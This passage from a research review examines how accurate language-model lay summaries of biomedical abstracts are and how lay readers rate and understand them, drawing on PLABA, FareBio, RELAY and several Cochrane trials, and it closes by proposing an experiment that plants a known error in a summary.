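In 2024, there were no human rewrites for comparison. The 19 systems scored from 74 to 98 for accuracy. The most accurate system used BART, a small, older model that its team had trained on Cochrane's lay summaries, but it scored only 49 for simplicity. A system built on GPT-4o had the best overall score, with 93 for accuracy and 92 for simplicity. The least accurate system used Llama 3.1 70B with default settings. That model is far larger than BART, so a model's size is a poor guide to its accuracy on this task.

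#### An invented set of results

The organisers' GPT-3.5 system also produced one of the most convincing fabrications in the competition when simplifying an abstract about neck and shoulder pain in Japanese women who had recently given birth (Ondov et al.). The prompt gave GPT-3.5 one sentence at a time, along with the earlier sentences and their simplified versions.

The second sentence was about the 308 women in the study, who had a medical examination a month after delivery. GPT-3.5 simplified it correctly but then continued the pattern of the prompt. Although it had not yet seen any of the study's results, it made up a results sentence in the style of the abstract and simplified that too. In this invented passage, 61.4% of the women had pain, which was worst in the neck, and the pain was linked to age, previous pain and work.

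The real abstract ends by naming different factors: the women's mental state, breastfeeding, a history of premenstrual syndrome, and anaemia during pregnancy. GPT-3.5 later simplified that sentence correctly, so a reader would find two lists of factors, one real and one invented, with nothing to show which was real.

Falcon, a small open model, made cruder errors. When rewriting an abstract about surgery for detached retinas, it repeatedly referred to 100 eyes, a number not in the source. Experts gave Falcon's rewrites only 20 for accuracy, so users would have had some warning of errors, but they would have had none with GPT-3.5 because its rewrites were usually right.

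Ondov and colleagues did not check all the output for invented passages, so nobody knows how common they were. The accuracy scores don't show this either, because an invented passage lowers them only if it falls in one of the three rated sentences.

### Newer models and tailored summaries

In *RELAY* (May 2026), Chan and colleagues had five models summarise abstracts of Cochrane reviews. One was GPT-5.2, the newest large model in these studies of biomedical lay summaries. The table compares a plain request with one that included a participant's profile, with details such as education, health knowledge and interests. A score of 1 means that the judge found full support in the abstract for every restated claim and in PubMed for every added explanation.

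| Model | Restated claims, plain request | Restated claims, with profile | Explanations, plain request | Explanations, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.642 | 0.509 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.606 | 0.505 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.671 | 0.515 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.628 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Tailoring doubled GPT-5.2's shortfall from a perfect score on restated claims, from 0.024 to 0.048. Even a small shortfall per claim could matter over a whole summary. If a summary restates 20 claims, errors are independent, and the whole shortfall comes from claims with no support, at least one such claim would appear in 38% of the plain summaries and 63% of the tailored ones.

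Chan and colleagues tried six ways of tailoring with each model. Some used the profile, either as a list or as a short first-person life story. Others supplied abstracts that the same reader or similar readers had seen, with the questions they had asked or the help they had wanted. Both scores were lower than with the plain request in all 30 combinations of model and method, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

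The largest drop was in Mistral's score for restated claims, which fell from 0.943 to 0.575 when the model received material from two similar readers. Mistral, a small model, may have confused the other abstracts with the one it was supposed to summarise, but Chan and colleagues do not report a cause.

The lower scores for explanations do not prove that tailored explanations were false more often, because a model given information about its reader may add everyday examples that a PubMed search is unlikely to confirm. The judge was also GPT-5.2.

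These results give little evidence about the error rates of the leading models released later in 2026. The only later model here is a version of Qwen3.5 with fewer than a billion parameters, which Evgin and colleagues tested with automatic metrics. In FareBio, doctors checked lay summaries by Claude and Gemini, but only by the 2024 versions.

### What else changes the rate

#### Rewording and simpler language

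In FareBio, summaries that reworded the source more tended to have more unsupported content. Fang and colleagues measured rewording by the share of a summary's words and short phrases that do not appear in the source. Its rank correlation with the share of true additions was 0.37 to 0.43, depending on phrase length. Its correlation with false statements was weaker, at 0.20 to 0.24.

Summaries in easier language also had more unsupported content, but the correlations were again weak. They ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 for true additions and from 0.13 to 0.28 for false statements, and the lowest of these could be due to chance. The calculations pool all seven systems, so they may partly reflect differences between models. For example, a model that copies heavily from the article will produce text that is both hard to read and well supported.

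PLABA offers less evidence of a conflict between simplicity and accuracy. Among the 2024 systems, an abstract's simplicity score was not closely related to its accuracy score. PLABA may have measured something different from FareBio, which counted even true explanations as unsupported. If simpler summaries differ mainly in having more true explanations, they would score worse in FareBio but not necessarily in PLABA.

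The simplest of the four sets of human rewrites was also the least accurate, and the most accurate set was the least simple. Four sets are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that people also find it hard to simplify text without losing accuracy.

#### The prompt and the material in it

The two experiments by August and colleagues used different models and prompts. In July 2022, GPT-3 simplified whole passages at a time, and 14 of the 120 passages it wrote (12%) contained false information. Nine included invented findings, such as a link between eating nuts and asthma that the study had not examined. The other five reversed the result. For example, one paper found that time spent playing video games did not lead to more aggressive behaviour, but GPT-3 wrote that it can.

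In May 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo explained the text one sentence at a time, the team found no false statements. They suggest the newer model may have been more factual, but the new prompt could also have helped. One team member did the checking both times and so may have missed some errors in specialised fields.

However, rewriting one sentence at a time does not reliably prevent errors. GPT-3.5 was also rewriting single sentences when it made up the results about neck pain. Its prompt did not include any later part of the abstract, so nothing there contradicted the made-up results.

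Another option is to give the model reference material. In the 2024 competition that Ondov and colleagues ran, one team entered Llama-3 8B both with and without documents from Wikipedia and Monash University. With the documents, accuracy rose from 93.7 to 94.3, a gain too small to be convincing, and simplicity fell from 84 to 70.

#### The abstract or the full article

A model given the full article instead of only the abstract has more facts to draw on, so more of its explanations will count as supported. It also has much more text to misread. In the eLife collection, abstracts average 217 tokens and articles average about 14,000.

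In October 2026, Evgin and colleagues compared the two kinds of input, using two models with about a billion parameters each. They conclude that abstracts give better summaries overall, but their overall score mostly reflects readability and resemblance to a human summary. The three metrics for factual consistency disagree. These are their scores for PLOS articles when the prompt contained no example summaries:

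| Model | Input | SummaC | FENICE | LongDocFACTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Abstract | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5 | Full article | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| MobileLLM-Pro | Abstract | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| MobileLLM-Pro | Full article | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

MobileLLM-Pro scores better with the abstract than with the full article on all three metrics. Qwen3.5 scores better with the full article on two of them, by a wide margin on SummaC. Its higher SummaC score may simply mean that it copied more. When Evgin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 on full eLife articles, its SummaC score reached 0.99, but its summaries were more than two school grades harder to read than those of the version trained on abstracts.

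No clinician checked these summaries, so the study does not show which input leads to fewer real errors. The result also may not apply to larger models, which can handle long texts better. Evgin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Llama 3.1 8B did better on several metrics after training on full articles.

### Why published rates cannot be lined up

Comparing these figures by date does not reliably show a trend, because some count summaries and others count sentences. In FactPICO, about 31% of GPT-4's summaries contained a false addition in 2023. In FareBio a year later, fewer than 5% of GPT-4 Turbo's sentences were false. Its summaries averaged nine sentences, so if just under 5% of sentences were false and the errors were independent, about 37% of the summaries would contain at least one false sentence. The two results are therefore compatible with no improvement.

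The studies also differ in what they count as an error and in what they compare the summary with:

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues, GPT-3 | Passages with false information | The original passages | 12% of passages |
| FactPICO, GPT-4 | False additions, including some distorted findings | The abstract and medical knowledge | 31% of summaries |
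| FareBio, seven systems | Anything unsupported, even if true | The abstract and the first section | 3% to 17% of sentences |
| PLABA 2023, GPT-3.5 | Lost information and statements that do not match | The abstract | 97.7 out of 100 |
| RELAY, GPT-5.2 | Restated claims without full support | The abstract | 0.976 out of 1 |

An error rate can change just because summaries are checked against a different text. An explanation taken from an article's introduction counts as supported in FareBio, but could count as unsupported in a study that checks summaries against only the abstract.

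None of these rates covers every kind of error. Peters and Chin-Yee found that half of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of medical abstracts had broad conclusions, but the rate of false statements could still be low, because a broad conclusion may be true. FareBio's doctors did not look for omissions, so a summary with no faulty sentences could still have left out a serious side effect.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable because they use the same articles, definitions and judges. The drop from 0.976 to 0.952 in RELAY is therefore better evidence about the effect of tailoring than either score is about how often GPT-5.2 gets a study wrong.

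## What lay readers notice and understand

Studies with lay readers either ask them to rate summaries or test what they understood. Neither method measures accuracy, but both come closer than error counts to showing what patients understand from a faulty summary. Readers mostly rated model-written summaries as highly as human-written ones, or higher, while the comprehension results are mixed.

### What ratings and comprehension tests measure

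Readers can tell whether they find a summary easy to follow, but its faithfulness is harder for them to rate because they have to compare it with the abstract, which most people find hard to understand. They would probably notice if the drug A summary gave 1,200 participants instead of the abstract's 120. But to see that "Drug A eases knee pain" overstates the result, they would need to know what a 95% interval of -0.1 to 1.1 means.

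Chan and colleagues distinguish perceived faithfulness, which readers rate, from verified faithfulness, which requires checking the claims against the source. Salvi and colleagues suggest clear guidelines for non-expert reviewers, which could make ratings more consistent but can't replace medical knowledge.

Comprehension tests usually consist of multiple-choice questions. What a good score means depends on the text from which the researchers took the correct answers. Here are four possible questions for someone who has read the faulty summary of drug A:

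| Question | Reader's answer | Correct answer according to the summary | Correct answer according to the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did people take drug A? | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Does drug A ease knee pain? | Yes | Yes | The trial could not tell |
| Which side effect did the trial report? | Don't know | Not covered | Nausea |
| How do NSAIDs work? | They kill nerves | They kill nerves | Not covered |

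This reader scores three out of three on a test written from the summary, but two of those points are for false beliefs. The same reader scores one out of three on a test written from the abstract, despite understanding every sentence of the summary, because that test measures both the reader's understanding and the summary's accuracy. It still doesn't detect the false claim about nerves, since the abstract doesn't cover how NSAIDs work.

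### Similar ratings but lower comprehension

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, used both methods with the same readers. They took 50 biomedical abstracts with human-written lay summaries and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, using a different prompt each time. Four prompts each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one asked for all four, and one set no goal.

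The 150 readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. None had medical training or graduate-level biology, but three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree. They did not know who had written the summaries. For each one, they:

1. answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results, and rated the summary's simplicity and coherence;
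2. wrote down what they remembered, with the summary hidden;
3. compared the summary with the abstract and rated how well it covered the content, how accurate it was and whether it added useful background.

GPT-4's summaries and the human-written ones received similar ratings. The only significant difference was that the GPT-4 version meant to be informative scored lower for background. The version meant to be simple got the lowest simplicity ratings. Readers answered significantly more questions correctly with the human-written summaries, even though GPT-4's scored as easier to read on readability formulas.

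Some readers may have failed because their version did not contain the answer, rather than because GPT-4's sentences were harder to understand. Readers could see the summary while answering, and the questions were the same for all seven versions. Llama-3 wrote the questions, but Guo and colleagues do not specify from which text. If it was the human-written summary, that version had an advantage because it was bound to contain the answers.

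Of ten automatic metrics, only QAEval significantly predicted how many questions readers got right, which fits this explanation. QAEval takes questions from a reference text and tests whether a program can answer them from the summary, so it also penalises missing facts.

The memory test could not detect errors in the summaries, because Guo and colleagues scored it by how many words a reader's account shared with the summary. A reader who accurately remembered a false statement would therefore score higher. They also contradict themselves about the outcome, reporting no significant difference in recall in the results section but better recall with human-written summaries in the discussion.

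Ratings were somewhat related to understanding. Among the 459 responses that passed stricter quality checks, those with a faithfulness rating one standard deviation higher had about 5 percentage points more correct answers. However, people who follow a summary easily may be more inclined to trust it, whether or not it is accurate. Guo and colleagues do not report having an expert check the summaries for errors.

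### Readers who could question a chatbot

In the RELAY reader study, model-written summaries did better than human-written ones on both measures. Chan and colleagues gave 50 people without medical training three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other Cochrane reviews, the participants asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, then read a summary that the model had personalised using that conversation.

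The average comprehension score was 9.83 out of 12 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.21 to 1.39. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

Something other than personalisation may explain the higher scores. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice could have raised their later scores, although scores did not rise steadily within either half of the study. The personalised summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words rather than 398, and readers had already discussed the topic with the chatbot. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 50 finished the study, and those who dropped out might have responded differently.

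GPT-4o wrote the questions so that the lay summary alone would be enough to answer them, and medical annotators selected four per review. This lay summary must have been the expert-written one, because the personalised summaries did not exist yet, so the questions did not obviously favour the model. The test is therefore also a partial check on accuracy, because a personalised summary that reversed a main finding would probably have lowered its reader's score.

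#### Perceived and verified faithfulness

The participants rated the personalised summaries higher than expert-written ones on all nine qualities they were asked about, including faithfulness (4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.05). In the same project, the automatic judge scored models' summaries as less faithful when they were tailored. This doesn't show that the participants were wrong, because the judge compared tailored summaries with untailored model output, not with expert-written summaries. Chan and colleagues do not report an error rate for the summaries the participants read.

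Ratings and comprehension were unrelated in this study, with no correlation stronger than 0.08. But a sample of 50 people could easily miss a connection as weak as the one Guo and colleagues found.

Readers' confidence in their own knowledge was also a poor guide to how well they understood the text. In Guo and colleagues' study, people who called themselves experts on the topic did worst on the questions. In RELAY, too, people who reported more familiarity with the topics tended to score lower, although this could be due to chance.

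#### How an addition misled a reader

Five participants scored more than one point lower with the personalised summaries, and Chan and colleagues read their conversations to find out why. One conversation was about a review that had found that programmes in childcare settings had little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The chatbot gave a plausible description of what such programmes often include, but this description was not in the abstract. The participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions.

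Another participant asked about the drugs acetylcysteine and carbocysteine. The chatbot emphasised that they were recommended for children over two, which was not entirely wrong. But the test question was about safety concerns in children under two, and the participant picked the older group. A third participant asked only about the meaning of terms and missed several questions about treatment results and side effects.

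These cases show how background information can displace a finding, but not how often it happens. The five readers had scored unusually high with the expert-written summaries, averaging about 11 out of 12, so their scores were likely to drop somewhat anyway. The misleading statements also came from the conversation and may not have appeared in the summary.

### Randomised trials with Cochrane summaries

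Three randomised trials compared ChatGPT's summaries with Cochrane's published summaries of the same reviews. Two were non-inferiority trials, which test whether the new version is worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance.

In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) compared summaries of 18 reviews. Eleven laypeople and two of the study's co-authors, both members of a Cochrane editorial group, rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT-4o's summaries got a median of 10 out of 10 for readability, compared with 8 for the human ones, and scored one point higher on both information and level of detail. The raters judged ChatGPT-4o's summaries good enough to submit in 64% of cases, compared with 36% for the human ones.

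The researchers deliberately did not correct any errors in ChatGPT's summaries, which makes the trial realistic, but they do not report how many there were. The editors' checklist had no item on whether the statements matched the review. It did have one on whether a summary sufficiently described the limitations of the evidence, which ChatGPT's summaries passed in only 64% of assessments and the human-written ones in 36%. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues did not test comprehension. They also based both ChatGPT's prompt and the checklist on Cochrane's guidance, which the human authors may not have followed as closely.

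#### Summaries that experts had corrected

*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* reports a trial of comprehension, HIET-1. Each of the 465 participants read three summaries, either Cochrane's own or versions that ChatGPT had drafted and people had checked. Participants answered 89.0% of the questions correctly with Cochrane's summaries and 88.9% with the AI-assisted ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about two percentage points either way, well within the trial's margin of ten points.

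According to the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), the ten questions for each summary were to include benefits, harms and the strength of the evidence. This is a broader test than three questions per summary, but scores were near 90%, which left little room for either version to do better.

The plan also allowed for up to three rounds of expert revision and a review by a patient or member of the public. The checkers found and corrected numerical errors before the trial began. HIET-1 is therefore good evidence that checked summaries of these three reviews work as well as Cochrane's. Because readers never saw the wrong numbers, the trial can't show whether they would have noticed them.

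Participants could not tell AI-assisted summaries from human ones. They attributed 56.3% of the AI-assisted summaries and 55.4% of the human ones to AI. Their trust was about the same in both groups, at 3.98 and 3.91 out of 5. One of the planned trust questions was about their confidence in the accuracy of the information, which is again perceived accuracy.

#### Patients deciding what to do

The third trial, published in November 2026, took place at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia. Its 133 participants had breast cancer that had not spread to other parts of the body. They read Croatian summaries from either Cochrane or ChatGPT-4o about exercise during treatment and about psychological support. The main outcome was how strongly they intended to follow these interventions, rated from 0 to 100.

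The trial found no significant overall difference in intention, comprehension, trust, clarity or confidence in the decision. Results varied somewhat by topic. For example, patients were more confident in their decision after reading ChatGPT's summary on psychological support than after reading Cochrane's.

Measuring intention is useful because a summary that oversells a treatment could change what patients do. The similar results suggest that ChatGPT's versions were not much more persuasive than the originals, but they don't show that either version was accurate. Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists the five outcomes above but no measure of accuracy.

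### Good summaries or unnoticed errors

These results could mean that model-written summaries serve lay readers about as well as human-written ones. HIET-1 supports this for summaries that experts have corrected. The evidence is weaker for uncorrected summaries. Readers like them, but in the study by Guo and colleagues, readers answered fewer questions correctly after reading them.

The results could also mean that readers don't notice the errors. Average ratings can't rule this out, because most summaries contain no serious error. In FareBio, at least 8% of each system's summaries contained false statements. At a rate of 8%, 24 of the 300 GPT-4 summaries in Guo and colleagues' study would contain one. Even if every reader of those 24 noticed the error and took a full point off the faithfulness rating, the average would fall by only 0.08 points on a five-point scale, so the ratings would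 look similar whether or not readers noticed the errors.

Even when experts check the same summaries, a study reveals little about how lay readers respond to false sentences if few of the summaries are wrong. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to summarize abstracts in lay language*, Shyr, Grout and colleagues (2024) had researchers and volunteers evaluate 192 sentences that ChatGPT-4 had written about 33 abstracts. The volunteers found the summaries more accessible than the abstracts, but accuracy was high, so there were few errors for them to notice.

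Both explanations may be partly right. A summary can help a reader understand most of a study and still leave them with one false belief about it.

### Testing readers with a known error

A better test would give readers the same summary with and without a known error:

1. Experts verify a summary, and the researchers make a copy that differs only in one error.
2. The researchers randomly assign readers to one of the two versions. A third group reads neither, to show what people already believe.
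3. All groups answer a question about the disputed point, with the correct answer taken from the article. Those who read a summary also rate its faithfulness.
4. Only then do the researchers ask whether anything seemed wrong, and afterwards they tell everyone the correct answer.

For drug A, one version could state that the trial could not tell whether the drug eases knee pain, and the other could state that the drug eases it. If the second version convinced more readers that the drug works but got the same faithfulness rating, readers would be believing the error without noticing it. A lower rating would suggest that they had noticed something. If neither beliefs nor ratings differed between the versions, the error might be harmless, or readers might have taken even the careful wording to mean that the drug works. Comparing both groups with the group that read nothing would help to distinguish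 these possibilities.

The researchers would need to repeat this with different kinds of error. Readers might notice a number that contradicts another sentence, but they cannot notice a side effect that the summary leaves out.

Such a study could be of ordinary size. If the error raised the share of readers who believe that drug A works from 50% to 65%, about 170 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. HIET-1 had more than 200 readers in each group.

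None of the reader studies described here made this comparison. The closest is the experiment with cancer abstracts, in which even clinicians and cancer researchers rated the treatments slightly more favourably when the abstract contained spin.
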